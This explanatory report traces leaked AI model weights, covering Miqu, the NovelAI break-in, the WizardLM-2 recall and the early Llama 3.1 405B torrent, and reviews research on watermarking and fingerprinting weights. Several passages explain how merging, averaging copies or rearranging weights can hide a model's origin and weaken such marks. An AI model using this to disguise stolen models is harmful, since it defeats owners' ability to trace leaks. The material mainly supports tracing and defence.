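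A user called sophosympatheia made Midnight Miqu for role-play and storytelling. Featherless' *Midnight-Miqu-70B-v1.0* (2024) describes the first version as a SLERP merge, which blends two models' weights along a curve instead of averaging them in a straight line. The merge was meant to combine Midnight Rose's writing style with Miqu's ability to handle long texts. For version 1.5, sophosympatheia used DARE, a method that randomly discards some of the differences between models and enlarges the rest to compensate.

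By the end of March, people were merging derivatives with one another. The Featherless page for Undi's *Miqu-MS-70B* (2024) lists a later version of MiquMaid and the first Midnight Miqu among its ingredients. At some later point, Hugging Face counted 102 models made directly from 152334H's conversion: 50 merges, 25 fine-tuned models, 14 quantized versions and 13 adapters. The count excludes anything made from miqudev's own files and models whose makers did not declare their source.

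### Models without a licence

None of these makers appears to have had Mistral's permission. For the 120B merge, wolfram warned in capital letters that it came from "a leaked asset", had no licence, and was to be used at people's own risk. He joked that nobody should use the 103B merge, then argued that nobody could restrict it. His reason was that weights produced by a machine have no copyright owner, which he presented as settled although it was not.

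sophosympatheia limited Midnight Miqu to personal use because of the leak, according to Featherless' *Midnight-Miqu-70B-v1.5* (2024). MiquMaid had a licence for non-commercial use. Shinoji Research gave up all rights to its "diffs", the changes it had trained itself, which was a more careful approach because it didn't claim to license Mistral's work. Two engineering students, Louis Garcia and Matthieu Jollard, put their merge of Senku and Miqu under Apache 2.0, which Mistral used for its official open models. Featherless' *ECE-TW3-JRGL-V1* (2024) repeats that label, so a business could easily have mistaken the model for one it was free to use.

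152334H first offered the 16-bit conversion under the permissive MIT licence, then replaced this with a "NOMERGE" licence that prohibited combining the weights with other models. In the *Performance* discussion, a user called Ont quoted 152334H's admission that the change "cannot be applied retroactively". Ont added that anyone could dequantize miqudev's files again and merge the result. Hugging Face counts 50 merges, which suggests that the new licence had little effect, though some of them were made before it was introduced.

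The licence labels could cover, at most, each maker's own additions. If copyright protects the weights, these makers couldn't grant rights that belonged to Mistral, or to Meta for whatever remained of Llama 2. If it doesn't, nobody needed a copyright licence to use them.

### Mistral's response

After his post on X, Mensch opened a pull request titled *Might consider attribution* on miqudev's Hugging Face page. One user called it the funniest pull request of all time. Several others asked Mistral to release the full-precision weights now that the model was out. This annoyed another user, who called Miqu a stolen early-access model and thought people should be grateful that Mistral had "let this model stay".

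Mistral did not publicly ask Hugging Face to remove Miqu, and there is no known takedown notice from the company. The most visible demand for removal came from a user, ziyadsuper2017, who reported the upload in *Ethical issue(s)*. He wanted it taken down unless miqudev explained where it came from, and worried that the leak would discourage companies from sharing models. Most people who replied opposed him. One promised to upload the files again if they were removed, and another said he was sharing them as a torrent.

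Mistral has not explained its restraint, so any explanation is inference. The simplest is that removal would not have worked. By 31 January, people had the original files, at least one 16-bit conversion and a first derivative model. Meta's notices had failed to clear LLaMA from Hugging Face the year before, and Mistral could expect the same result.

Mistral also had less to lose than cekal feared. On 30 January, cekal had worried that the leak could do a lot of damage because Mistral Medium was the company's "main cash cow", but customers who paid for Medium got a hosted service with a proper licence, and Mistral Large was less than a month away. Mensch's post fits this explanation, since he stressed the model's age and told readers to "stay tuned" for better ones.

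Reputation may have mattered too. Mistral owed much of its standing to developers who liked its free models, including many of the people now using Miqu. Joking about attribution did not hurt its reputation with them, and it made clear that the model they admired was Mistral's work.

wolfram thought Mistral had left the model alone because nobody can copyright weights. This is the least convincing explanation, because the same doubt hadn't stopped Meta from sending notices. Miqu's origin in Llama 2 could have made a claim more awkward, since Mistral would have been asserting ownership of a model built on Meta's. But Mistral still had a possible claim against the customer, whose contract presumably restricted sharing. It could have pursued that privately without removing a single file.

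Some of Miqu's users still hoped for an official release. In *Miqu / Mistral Medium f16 / bf16 weights*, Nexesenex later asked Mistral to publish the 16-bit version for people whose computers couldn't run Mistral Large. The saved copy of the page shows no replies. In July 2024, someone used the name "miqu-2" for an upload of a leaked Meta model.

miqudev's original page was still online in November 2025. safesign, in *miqu 70b*, had also made a complete duplicate under the name "v0.2", which someone searching for Miqu could easily miss. Senku was still on Hugging Face in May 2026, and so were the files in NeverSleep's *MiquMaid-v1-70B* in June. Both of wolfram's large merges were available in August 2026, although the quantized 103B version had only 28 downloads in a month and the 120B version five. Featherless also still listed 152334H's conversion and Midnight Miqu v1.5 that year.

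## NovelAI, WizardLM-2 and Llama 3.1 405B

Mistral let Miqu stay online, so that case doesn't show how well a determined recall would have worked. The developers of NovelAI and WizardLM-2 tried to withdraw their models. Meta had less reason to do so because Llama 3.1 405B leaked a day before its release.

### The NovelAI break-in

Anlatan, the company that runs NovelAI, launched an image generator on 3 October 2022. It had built the generator by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion, an image model whose weights anyone could download, on a large collection of anime pictures. On 7 October, Anlatan announced that someone had broken into its GitHub account and other repositories the day before. The models were soon circulating as a torrent on 4chan.

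Users could check that the files were genuine by comparing their output with NovelAI's. An image generator starts from random noise, which is determined by a number called the seed, so the same model should produce the same picture when given the same prompt, seed and settings. People running the leaked files at home reproduced a NovelAI picture of the anime character Asuka Langley almost exactly. The company, Anlatan (2022), later confirmed that the files were genuine when it accused a user of distributing "our model and development code" in a takedown notice that GitHub published at the end of November.

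The notice named one project, a version of the leaked software for graphics cards with little memory, and 23 forks. According to Anlatan, the project's instructions linked to the stolen files, and one of its folders contained code copied from the company's private servers. This gave Anlatan a firmer copyright claim than Meta later had against Presser's download script, because people had certainly written the code. GitHub gave at least some of the owners a chance to make changes before it disabled anything.

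Anlatan said this was the second time it had caught the same user, who seems to have adapted by renaming the project. Sixteen of the forks had "NovelAI" in their titles, while the project itself and the other seven forks used "ImageAI". A fork normally keeps the name the original had when it was copied, so the owner had probably removed "NovelAI" from the project's name after most of the copies were made. Anyone searching GitHub for "NovelAI" would then have missed the original.

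### How merges carried the NovelAI weights

Renaming a project hides it from a search, but merging models hides their origin more thoroughly because the resulting file matches none of the originals. Hobbyists had been merging versions of Stable Diffusion since shortly after its release, and NovelAI's model became their favourite starting point for anime.

One popular merge, Berry Mix, came with a public recipe that listed NovelAI's model first. It had two steps. The first took the changes that fine-tuning had made to a second model and added them to NovelAI's weights. The second averaged in a third model at 25 per cent strength. Here is what happens to a single made-up weight, if its value in the original Stable Diffusion was 0.40:

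| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NovelAI's weight | | 0.50 |
| Add the second model's changes | 0.50 + (0.44 − 0.40) | 0.54 |
| Average in the third model | 0.75 × 0.54 + 0.25 × 0.46 | 0.52 |

The final value, 0.52, includes NovelAI's weight multiplied by 0.75, but it doesn't appear in any of the models that went into it. Someone who checked the finished file against a list of stolen files would find no match.

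The best-known merge, Anything V3, appeared in November 2022. The page for its most widely used upload gave readers no reason to suspect a theft. It included no recipe for the merge and offered the model under CreativeML OpenRAIL-M, the original Stable Diffusion licence, which permits commercial use.

There is strong evidence that Anything V3 descends from NovelAI's model. The weakest piece is a shared setting. Stable Diffusion uses a separate component, CLIP, to turn a prompt into numbers, and normally takes them from CLIP's last layer. NovelAI trained its model on the second-to-last layer instead, so users have to set "CLIP skip" to 2. Users of Anything V3 were told to do the same. But NovelAI had described this technique publicly, so anyone could have trained another model that way.

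Better evidence comes from the VAE, the part of the model that turns its compressed version of an image into pixels. Users compared checksums, short codes calculated from a file's contents, and found that the VAE file distributed with Anything V3 was identical to the one in the NovelAI leak. Two separate training runs would not produce the same file, so whoever made Anything V3 had the stolen files and used at least one unchanged. This doesn't prove that the rest of the model came from NovelAI, but it would be odd to take only the VAE.

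Other people merged Anything V3 into further models, and many more trained low-rank adapters on the leaked model. By 2023, much of the anime art that hobbyists made with Stable Diffusion probably used models or adapters derived in part from the stolen weights. No one has a reliable count, because people who merged models often didn't know what those models contained.

### NovelAI's own release

NovelAI eventually published the model itself. On the download page, NovelAI calls it "our oldest anime model" and offers the weights for research and personal use. The release was online by 11 September 2024, when TheFresh (2024) suggested minor corrections to the page in *Update README.md*. That was nearly two years after the break-in. NovelAI later released the weights of its second anime model on similar terms.

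NovelAI left out some components to keep the download small, and told users to copy them from Stable Diffusion 1.4. It applied both the licence that came with Stable Diffusion and a Creative Commons licence that prohibits commercial use and requires anyone who shares an adapted version to credit NovelAI and use the same terms. Models like Anything V3 don't meet those conditions, so the official release did not resolve their legal position.

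NovelAI's official release of its weights made it easier to check whether a merged model was derived from them, because people no longer need a stolen copy to make the comparison.

NovelAI hasn't said why it published the model. By then the model had little commercial value, since anyone who wanted a free copy could already find one and the company was selling much better models. NovelAI's *Image Generation Models* describes a fourth generation and calls the third its "previous" one. Takedown notices hadn't stopped the first model from circulating, but paying customers had a reason to stay because the newer models were available only from NovelAI.

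### WizardLM-2

Anlatan was pursuing strangers who held stolen files. The WizardLM-2 team, however, controlled the account that had published the model's weights and could delete them at any time, so its case is the clearest test of whether a quick recall works.

The team worked at Microsoft Research Asia. Its first WizardLM was among the LLaMA derivatives that Nomic AI tested in 2023. WizardLM, in *Introducing WizardLM-2*, announced three new models and published two of them:

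| Model | Licence | Status at the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| WizardLM-2 8x22B | Apache 2.0 | Published |
| WizardLM-2 7B | Apache 2.0 | Published |
| WizardLM-2 70B | Llama 2 Community License | Promised "in the coming days" |

The 8x22B was the most important of these. The team had fine-tuned it from Mixtral 8x22B, which Mistral had released the week before, using examples written by other AI models. The team reported that in its own evaluation, people comparing answers rated the model close to a November 2023 version of GPT-4. Many people wanted to try a free model with that result.

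Reports differ on the day WizardLM-2 was released. Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers*, which quotes the technology news site The Information, gives the date as Tuesday 16 April 2024, while the team's post on Hugging Face is dated 15 April. The earlier date is correct. X includes the time of posting in each post's ID number, and the ID of the team's announcement there shows that it was posted at 15:47 UTC on Monday 15 April, shortly before midnight in Beijing. The team apologised on Tuesday.

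The reports agree that the weights disappeared within hours, but none gives the hour. On the announcement page, a user wrote that they had gone "about 20 minutes ago" and asked whether they would return. Others accused Hugging Face of censorship, until someone pointed out that the decision was more likely Microsoft's.

### The missed test

In a post on X reproduced by Windows Report (2024), the team said it had last released a model months earlier and was "unfamiliar with the new release process". It had "accidentally missed" toxicity testing and was now completing the test quickly. Teiss' *Microsoft pulls WizardLM-2 AI model due to missed toxicity testing* adds that the team promised to release the model again afterwards.

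An employee familiar with Microsoft's process told The Information that the company's Deployment Safety Board had to approve every model before release, after testing whether it could do harmful things such as creating violent or disturbing content. So the team had skipped an approval as well as a test. Nothing in the publishing process seems to have stopped them, because researchers with the password to a Hugging Face account could publish a model whether or not the board had seen it.

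The explanation is believable because the team had published models before, it announced this one under its own name, and the mistake embarrassed the people involved. Some users believed instead that Microsoft had pulled the model because it competed with OpenAI, in which Microsoft was a large investor, but they offered no evidence. Microsoft declined to comment to the news site 404 Media.

### What the withdrawal achieved

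The recall failed almost at once. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reported that several people had downloaded the weights in the few hours they were available and re-uploaded them to Hugging Face and GitHub.

A few hours was long enough to download even the larger WizardLM-2 model, which was fine-tuned from Mixtral 8x22B. Mixtral 8x22B has about 141 billion parameters, so a 16-bit copy of the fine-tuned model takes up about 282 GB. At 40 MB a second, the speed of Presser's LLaMA mirror, that takes just under two hours to download.

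One of the new copies came from alpindale, who had also posted an early conversion of Miqu. In *winner winner chicken dinner*, a discussion on Hugging Face, users thanked alpindale and discussed the quantized versions they were already running. One was impressed by the model at about 2 bits per weight. Another called it "really good at coding" at about 4 bits. A third had downloaded the original before it disappeared and was waiting for Mistral's base model, apparently to try to reduce WizardLM-2's refusals.

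Companies also kept the model available. DeepInfra's *WizardLM-2-7B* (2024) offers the smaller model as a paid service and dates its copy to 07:15 UTC on 16 April, less than 16 hours after the announcement. The page was still online in April 2026 with Microsoft's logo at the top, so a customer could easily think Microsoft supports the model.

Another hosting company, OctoAI, had put the 8x22B online just before Microsoft withdrew it. It kept the model running, under the name "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned", and asked a testing company called Vijil to do the kind of test that the team had missed. Vijil gave the model 9,900 provocative prompts and used another model to judge whether each answer was toxic. OctoAI's *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B* reports the percentage of answers that passed:

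| Type of prompt | Number of prompts | Mixtral 8x22B, before fine-tuning | Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | WizardLM-2 8x22B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text to continue | 2,850 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Adversarial attacks | 50 | 100 | 100 | 96.0 |
| Insults | 1,000 | 75.6 | 95.4 | 96.5 |
| Profanity | 1,000 | 79.6 | 96.4 | 96.4 |
| Severe toxicity | 1,000 | 79.8 | 96.8 | 97.4 |
| Identity attacks | 1,000 | 86.8 | 99.0 | 100 |
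| Flirtation, sexual content and threats | 3,000 | 94.4 | 99.6 | 99.6 |

OctoAI gave WizardLM-2 an overall score of 98.33, compared with 92.93 for Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, an official Mistral model that had been available for months. The second figure can't be an average of the results, because Mixtral 8x7B Instruct scored at least 95.4 on every type of prompt. Counting each prompt equally gives 98.9 for WizardLM-2, 98.6 for Mixtral 8x7B Instruct and 90.4 for WizardLM-2's base model. WizardLM-2 was therefore about as well behaved as a model already widely used, and much better behaved than its base model.

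OctoAI was selling access to WizardLM-2, so it had an interest in a good result. The test also looked mainly for offensive language, so it can't show whether the model would have passed the Deployment Safety Board's own checks or whether it could help someone do something dangerous. Still, it suggests that Microsoft recalled a fairly ordinary model because it lacked an approval, not because anyone had found a serious fault.

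OctoAI also noticed that the withdrawal had increased demand. People sought out the model because they assumed that one withdrawn over toxicity must have unusually few restrictions.

### Why Microsoft had little left to try

Microsoft's only efforts on record to take down WizardLM-2 are the deletions from the team's own pages on Hugging Face and GitHub. It is not known to have sent any takedown notices over the model, although Windows Report's headline, *Microsoft's efforts to take down the unrefined WizardLM 2 go in vain*, implies a campaign against the copies.

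The licence is the most likely reason. Apache 2.0 grants everyone who receives the work a "perpetual" and "irrevocable" right to copy, change and redistribute it. Meta could tell the people sharing LLaMA that they had never had permission, but Microsoft's researchers had given everyone permission, and deleting the files didn't revoke it. Microsoft could perhaps have argued that the team had no authority to grant the licence without the board's approval. That would have been hard to argue against people who had downloaded a Microsoft model from a Microsoft page, and it would have made developers wary of every other model the company released.

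The official release does not appear to have come back, despite the team's promise of a quick test. On 26 April, ten days after the apology, ethanc8 (2024) wrote in *Mirrors of deleted WizardLM models* that the team seemed to have deleted all its models, and began a list of copies. The list included several versions of WizardMath, an older family built for mathematics. Some of these had been public for months, and anyone who had already downloaded them still had them, but newcomers had to rely on strangers' copies. ethanc8 had not checked the listed copies against the originals and urged caution.

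Microsoft did manage to withhold WizardLM-2 70B, because the team had announced it but hadn't yet uploaded the weights. Users still hoped for it after Microsoft took down the other two models, but it seems never to have come out. Withdrawing those two the same day hardly worked, because they had already been public for a few hours.

### Llama 3.1 405B, one day early

Meta released Llama 3.1 on 23 July 2024. Its largest version had 405 billion parameters, about six times as many as the largest LLaMA of 2023. GenAI360's newsletter *A Small Language Model Week, GPT-4 Mini, Llama-3 405B Leaked*, published on the day of the release, says the model had leaked the day before through a page on Hugging Face and then 4chan.

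The Hugging Face upload was reportedly called "miqu-2", after the Mistral leak six months earlier. It was soon deleted, though it isn't clear whether by the uploader, Hugging Face or Meta. By then there was a torrent. Wallstreetcn's *Meta's Llama-3.1-405B leaked, available for download, outperforming GPT-4o!* (2024) gave its size as 763.84 "G", and AI News' *Llama 3.1* (2024) gave it as 764 GiB, or about 820 GB.

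People had doubts about the files. AI News, which uses a language model to summarise online discussions, listed the base model as available for download and called reports of the leak "likely false" in the same issue. The torrent's size supports the reports. At 2 bytes per parameter, 820 GB is enough for 410 billion parameters, about 1 per cent more than the model's name implies, so the torrent was the right size for a full 16-bit copy. Meta published its own files the next day, so anyone who still had doubts could use those instead.

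How the weights got out is less certain. Reddit users said that a Hugging Face page containing the model had been visible for a time two days before the launch, so somebody could have copied it then. The leaker could also have been at one of Meta's partners. Many hosting companies offered the model within hours of its release, so they must have received the weights in advance. Microsoft was one of these partners. In a separate leak, benchmark scores for the new models, but not the weights, had already appeared in a GitHub project belonging to its cloud service, Azure.

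Some people suspected Meta of leaking the model on purpose to attract attention, but nobody produced evidence for this. Meta had little need for the publicity, since it was about to release the model for free.

### Who could run it

The 2023 leak had put LLaMA within reach of anyone with a decent gaming computer. The 405B model was far too large for that. These are the sizes of the weights alone, leaving out the extra memory that a model needs while it works:

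| Precision | Size of the weights | Hardware that could hold them |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 810 GB | Two servers, each with eight 80 GB cards |
| 8 bits | 405 GB | One such server |
| 4 bits | 203 GB | Three 80 GB cards, or nine 24 GB gaming cards |

Willison (2024) noted in *Introducing Llama 3.1*, on the day of the release, that Meta had prepared its own 8-bit version of Llama 3.1 405B so that the model would fit on a single server. He expected to run the 8-billion-parameter model at home instead.

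The most popular advice on Reddit was that anyone who had to ask how to run the 405B at home couldn't do it. A few people tried anyway. One planned to put a 4-bit version on seven 24 GB cards, which hold 168 GB in total, so part of the model would have had to go in the computer's slower ordinary memory. Others suggested renting a server with a very large amount of ordinary memory for $200 to $250 a month. They expected it to produce one or two tokens per second, so a hundred-word answer would take a minute or two.

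### Why the early copy mattered so little

The download alone used up most of the head start. Wallstreetcn reported a speed of about 14 MB a second, which it considered decent, and at that rate 820 GB takes a little over 16 hours. Someone who began on the evening of 22 July would have finished on the 23rd, the day Meta put the same model on its own page.

The early downloaders then had no lasting advantage. On the official download page, *Llama-3.1-405B* (2024), Meta asks users to share their contact details and accept a licence, and people who took the torrent avoided both. But these conditions were much lighter than the application process for the first LLaMA. Some Reddit users wanted the leaked files because they contained the base model, which lacks the later training that teaches a model to refuse requests, but Meta published that version too. No well-known derivative appears to have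 depended on the early copy, and Meta does not seem to have pursued anyone over it.

The result would have been different if the model had leaked months earlier, or if Meta had intended to keep it private. Epoch AI's *Llama 3.1-405B* ranks the model second of the 67 that Epoch was tracking at the time of release, so it was much more capable relative to its competitors than Miqu had been.

Even a leak on the last day before release takes away the developer's chance to change its mind. If Meta had found a serious problem on the morning of 23 July, it could have cancelled its own release but could not have stopped the torrent. Microsoft's team realized only after publishing WizardLM-2 that it had missed a test, so such late discoveries do happen. There is no sign that Meta had similar doubts about Llama 3.1.

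Mark Zuckerberg doubted that companies could keep weights secret for long. In his argument for open release, published with Llama 3.1 405B, he wrote that "stealing models that fit on a thumb drive is relatively easy", as quoted in DailyAI's *Meta releases Llama 3.1 models, sticks with open strategy*. He was writing about foreign spies and the industry in general, and did not mention the model's appearance on 4chan the day before.

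## How a leaked copy can be traced

Identifying a suspicious model found online takes different evidence from identifying who leaked it. Researchers showed that Miqu came from Llama 2 just by comparing the two sets of weights. Mistral could have identified the leaker this way only if each customer's copy had been slightly different.

### Personal links and marked copies

The LLaMA torrent contained the personal download link that Meta had sent to one applicant. Presser, writing as shawwn, thought Meta could identify that person by looking up the link in its records.

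A link is easy to set up, but the leaker could have deleted this one, which was in a script next to the weights. The weights themselves probably carried no personal mark. Di Ferrante, an engineer, compared Meta's official files with the leaked ones and found that they matched. They should have differed if Meta had altered each applicant's copy.

A watermark in the weights is harder to lose, because it is copied with them. Mensch said that Miqu had one, but he didn't say whether each customer's copy had a different one. If every copy had the same watermark, it could show only that the model was Mistral's. In *Might consider attribution*, a user asked whether the leaker had avoided the watermark by quantizing the model. Another replied that the version Mistral gave its partners was already quantized, which fits Mensch's description.

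Three days after the upload, Mensch knew that the leaker worked for an early-access customer. He could have learned this from a watermark unique to that customer's copy, from a confession, or because only one customer had received that version.

Neither the link nor the watermark has led to a publicly named person.

### How a weight watermark works

Uchida, Nagai and colleagues (2017), in *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks*, described a way to hide a message in a model's weights. They believed it was the first. It works like this:

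1. The owner picks some of the weights and a message made of bits.
2. The owner fills a secret table, or matrix, with random numbers. It has one row for each bit and one column for each chosen weight.
3. To read a bit, the owner multiplies each weight by the number in its column of that bit's row, then adds up the results. A total of zero or more means 1, and a negative total means 0.
4. During training, an extra penalty pushes the weights towards values that give the right message.

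Training always tries to reduce a number called the loss, which measures the model's mistakes. Uchida and colleagues added a second term to it:

total loss = ordinary loss + 0.01 × watermark loss

To calculate the watermark loss, they converted each total *s* into a number between 0 and 1, *y* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−s). A bit that should be 1 adds −ln *y* to the loss, and a bit that should be 0 adds −ln(1 − *y*). The loss is therefore large when a total is far on the wrong side of zero.

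Suppose the owner wants to hide the message 10 in three weights, 0.20, −0.10 and 0.40. The secret row for the first bit is 1, 2, −1, which gives:

(1 × 0.20) + (2 × −0.10) + (−1 × 0.40) = −0.40

This is negative, so the first bit is 0 when it should be 1. The second bit is wrong too. Two small training steps that follow only the watermark loss change the weights to about 0.41, 0.02 and 0.19:

| | Secret row | Total before | Bit before | Total after | Bit after |
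|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First bit | 1, 2, −1 | −0.40 | 0 | 0.26 | 1 |
| Second bit | −1, 1, 1 | 0.10 | 1 | −0.20 | 0 |

The message now reads 10, and the watermark loss has fallen from 1.66 to 1.17. Someone without the matrix sees three ordinary-looking numbers.

Matching a two-bit message is very weak evidence that a model was marked, since an unmarked model would match it one time in four. Uchida and colleagues hid 256 bits. If an unmarked model's bits behave like coin tosses, the chance that all 256 match is about 1 in 10^77.

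The weights in the toy example had to change a lot because there were only three. Uchida and colleagues used one layer of a small image-recognition network and spread the message over 576 numbers, each the average of 64 weights. A network with many weights has many combinations that work about equally well, so training could find one that also contained the message. The marked network misclassified 7.97 per cent of test pictures, compared with 8.04 per cent for an unmarked one. Editing the weights after training instead had raised the error rate to 10.57 per cent by the time every bit of the message was correct.

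Fine-tuning the watermarked network on pictures changed none of the watermark's bits. Deleting the smallest 65 per cent of the layer's weights also changed none, and deleting 80 per cent changed only two. Uchida and colleagues didn't test quantization, which they expected to do less damage. The watermark was weaker against the addition of a second watermark, which corrupted 30.9 per cent of the original bits in the smallest layer they tried but only 0.4 per cent in the largest.

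### A different mark for each recipient

Uchida and colleagues suggested giving each recipient's copy a different message so that the owner could tell the copies apart. Their method requires fine-tuning the model again for every recipient, which is tolerable for a handful of early-access customers but would take a lot of computing for thousands.

Several newer methods avoid the repeated training. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) describes a way to put a signature in each user's copy without training the model or changing its output. This is possible because different sets of weights can perform the same calculation. *EmbTracker* (2026) changes the numbers that represent a secret trigger word, with a different trigger for each recipient. If a copy leaks, the model's owner tries each recipient's trigger on it until one works.

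The most detailed results come from *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (Liu, Shin and Wang, 2026), which cites the LLaMA and Mistral leaks as motivation. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few of many small sub-networks, called experts. Each licensee gets a code of 16 symbols, each with four possible values. The owner trains 64 small adapters once, one for each value at each position. To make a new copy, the owner merges the 16 adapters that spell the licensee's code into the model.

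The adapters have almost no effect until someone enters a secret trigger. Each of the 16 positions has its own trigger, which makes the router choose a particular expert, and the choice reveals the symbol at that position. An owner who has the leaked weights can also compare them with the original model to see which adapters they contain.

Liu and colleagues tested this with up to 10,000 licensees and matched every copy to the right licensee. They could usually do this through an API as well, recovering 234 of 240 codes in full from only the text that the models returned. The marks lowered the models' accuracy to 96.9 per cent of its original level on average. One model's score on school mathematics fell from 67.4 to 62.7 per cent, which a paying customer might notice.

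Recipients can try to obscure the marks by pooling their copies and averaging the weights. *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (2025) adds noise to hide where the marks are. Liu and colleagues instead chose codes that leave evidence in the averaged weights of who took part. They report identifying at least one member of groups of up to 100, but that result needs at least 128 adapters instead of 64 and only 100 licensees, so the largest group included every licensee. With 64 adapters and 10,000 licensees, they could reliably trace groups of up to five. That would have been enough for the Miqu leak, which Mensch blamed on one employee.

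### Fingerprints in the weights

An owner has to add a watermark before the model leaks, but can use a fingerprint afterwards because it relies on features the model already has. The simplest fingerprint is a checksum, but it no longer matches once someone merges the model with another, as people did with NovelAI's.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a test based on the order of a model's hidden units, the small calculating elements inside each layer. Training starts from random values, so chance determines which unit ends up doing which job. The test pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other. If one model descends from the other, unit 1 should usually pair with unit 1, unit 2 with unit 2, and so on. If the models were trained separately, the pairing should be in random order. Because these layers have thousands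 of units, the pairs are extremely unlikely to line up by chance.

Zhu and colleagues compared three 70-billion-parameter models with Llama 2 70B. For each, they calculated a p-value, the probability that two unrelated models would match at least this well:

| Model compared with Llama 2 70B | p-value |
|---|---|
| Miqu | Below 10^−307 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.571 |
| Palmyra-Fin 70B | 0.539 |

Miqu's result was too small for the computer to store accurately. It confirmed Mensch's account that the model was retrained from Llama 2. The Miqu files tested have the same name as alpindale's early conversion, so the link to Llama 2 was evidently still clear after one person had quantized the weights and another had converted them back. The test couldn't show that Mistral did the retraining, because Zhu and colleagues had none of Mistral's private models to compare with Miqu.

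Zhu and colleagues also tested 21 smaller models and correctly identified all 69 related pairs. One of these models started from Llama 2 and was trained on another 750 billion tokens. Someone can hide a copy from the basic test by rearranging its weights in a way that doesn't change its answers. The researchers designed a second test that allows for this, but it doesn't give exact probabilities.

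Other fingerprints compare the numbers that models produce internally as they read the same text. These can be badly misleading. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, tried six methods on 56 models from seven families, and counted any similarity score of 0.5 or more as a match:

| Method | What it compares | Related pairs matched | Unrelated pairs rejected |
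|---|---|---|---|
| PCS | The weights themselves | 91.7% | 100% |
| ICS | Combinations of weights that don't depend on their order | 93.9% | 100% |
| REEF | Internal numbers at one layer | 100% | 0% |
| CREF | Internal responses to chosen concepts | 100% | 2.1% |
| AttnDiff | Changes in which words the model attends to | 100% | 28.6% |
| TrFP | How much each layer changes the internal numbers | 100% | 100% |

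REEF classified every model as a relative of every other. Tang and colleagues think this happens because models trained on similar text represent it in similar ways, even if their developers never shared any weights. A higher threshold would reject more false matches but also miss some real ones.

The researchers who ran the comparison also developed TrFP, the method with the perfect score. Its average similarity between an original and its derivative was almost 1.00 after fine-tuning, 0.88 after quantization and 0.81 after merging, all well above 0.5. PCS, which compares the weights directly, was less reliable after long training. Its score fell from 0.998 for a model fine-tuned on 5 million tokens to 0.508 for one fine-tuned on 700 billion. Most hobbyists' fine-tunes use a number of tokens much closer to 5 million.

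### Fingerprints in the answers

A company that secretly runs a leaked model behind an API doesn't reveal the weights, so an investigator can examine only the model's answers. In *SetPrint*, Han, Kang and colleagues (2026) sent pairs of models the same programming questions, then sent the questions again with letters swapped in five of the words. A derivative should react to the typos much as its source does.

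When Han and colleagues set the threshold so that at most 1 per cent of unrelated models triggered a false alarm, their method detected about 40 per cent of derivatives. REEF, which needs access to the model's internals, detected 63 per cent at the same false alarm rate. If an investigator checked the answers of 1,000 services, ten of which used a leaked model, Han's method would identify about four of the ten and falsely implicate about ten others. These results could help the investigator decide which services to examine more closely, but they would not be enough to accuse anyone.

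An owner can get much clearer answers by training the model, before release, to give an odd reply to a secret question. Researchers often call these planted replies fingerprints too, although they work more like watermarks. Quantization seems to do them little harm. *FPEdit* (2025) reports that its planted replies worked nearly perfectly at both 8 and 4 bits, and those in *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) also survived.

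Fine-tuning and merging are more likely to remove these planted replies. *KinGuard* (2026) reports that fine-tuning completely erased those planted by an older method, Chain&Hash, and *DNF* (2026) reports a fall to 0 per cent for what appears to be the same method. Their results conflict for another method, IF. *DNF* found that it kept all its replies after fine-tuning and held up well in merges, while *KinGuard* found that a version of it was unreliable after fine-tuning and quickly disappeared in merges.

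The two sets of experiments used different models and training data, which may explain the disagreement. *KinGuard* also presents a competing method, whose replies stayed close to 100 per cent intact when the model was merged with one built for mathematics. *FPEdit* found that its own replies faded as the other model's share of the merge grew. An owner therefore can't assume that a planted reply will survive just because it did in one paper.

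### What an owner can do with a match

A match can support a legal claim. If a watermark identifies one customer, the developer knows whose contract to enforce, and a fingerprint can show that a supposedly original model is a derivative covered by someone's licence. Liu and colleagues expect owners to rely mainly on the weights, obtained by court order if necessary, and to use a model's answers as supporting evidence.

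The other side could reasonably question a watermark read with a method like that of Uchida and colleagues, because anyone can invent a matrix afterwards that extracts a chosen message from any model. In the toy example, reversing the signs in a row flips its bit. The owner would need proof that the matrix existed before the leak, perhaps from a third party who had kept a copy.

Even a genuine mark shows only whose copy leaked. An intruder could have stolen the copy from a customer, or any of the customer's employees, who may number in the hundreds, could have leaked it. If everyone downloads the same files, as with WizardLM-2, a mark can't identify an individual recipient.

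Marks might also deter people who know about them from leaking. Miqu's mark didn't stop the employee who leaked the model, but that employee may not have known about it. It's hard to say how well marks deter leaks, because nobody can count the leaks they prevent.

No mark or fingerprint removes a copy or stops it from running.

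## Why copies outlast takedowns

A takedown removes a copy from a known address. To get rid of a leaked model, a developer would have to remove every complete copy, including those on people's own disks, because anyone who still has a copy can share it again.

### How one copy can supply everyone

A web link points to a place, but a torrent link identifies the files by what is in them. Cohen (2008), in *The BitTorrent Protocol Specification*, describes the method:

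1. Whoever makes the torrent cuts the files into pieces of equal size and calculates a 20-byte checksum, called a hash, for each piece.
2. The hashes go into a description of the torrent, along with the sizes and suggested names of the files.
3. A hash of this description identifies the torrent. Two computers exchange pieces only if they both send the same one.
4. A downloader checks each piece against its hash before offering it to others.

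The four LLaMA models came to 235 GB, but the hash that identifies their torrent is only 40 characters long, so it fits easily in a forum post. Torrent software can use the hash to find people who have the files, either through a tracker (a server that lists them) or, on most torrents, by asking other users' computers. Shutting down one tracker therefore doesn't stop the sharing.

On BitTorrent, a person who shares a complete copy is called a seeder, and one reachable seeder is enough for everyone else to finish downloading. The software checks each downloaded piece against the torrent's hashes, so a stranger's copy is as good as the original uploader's.

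### Copies that notices miss

Someone who downloads a leaked model and then disconnects has a copy that no search will find. The developer can't tell from download counts who kept the files. Even if it had the files removed from every public page, it could not confirm that no copies remained.

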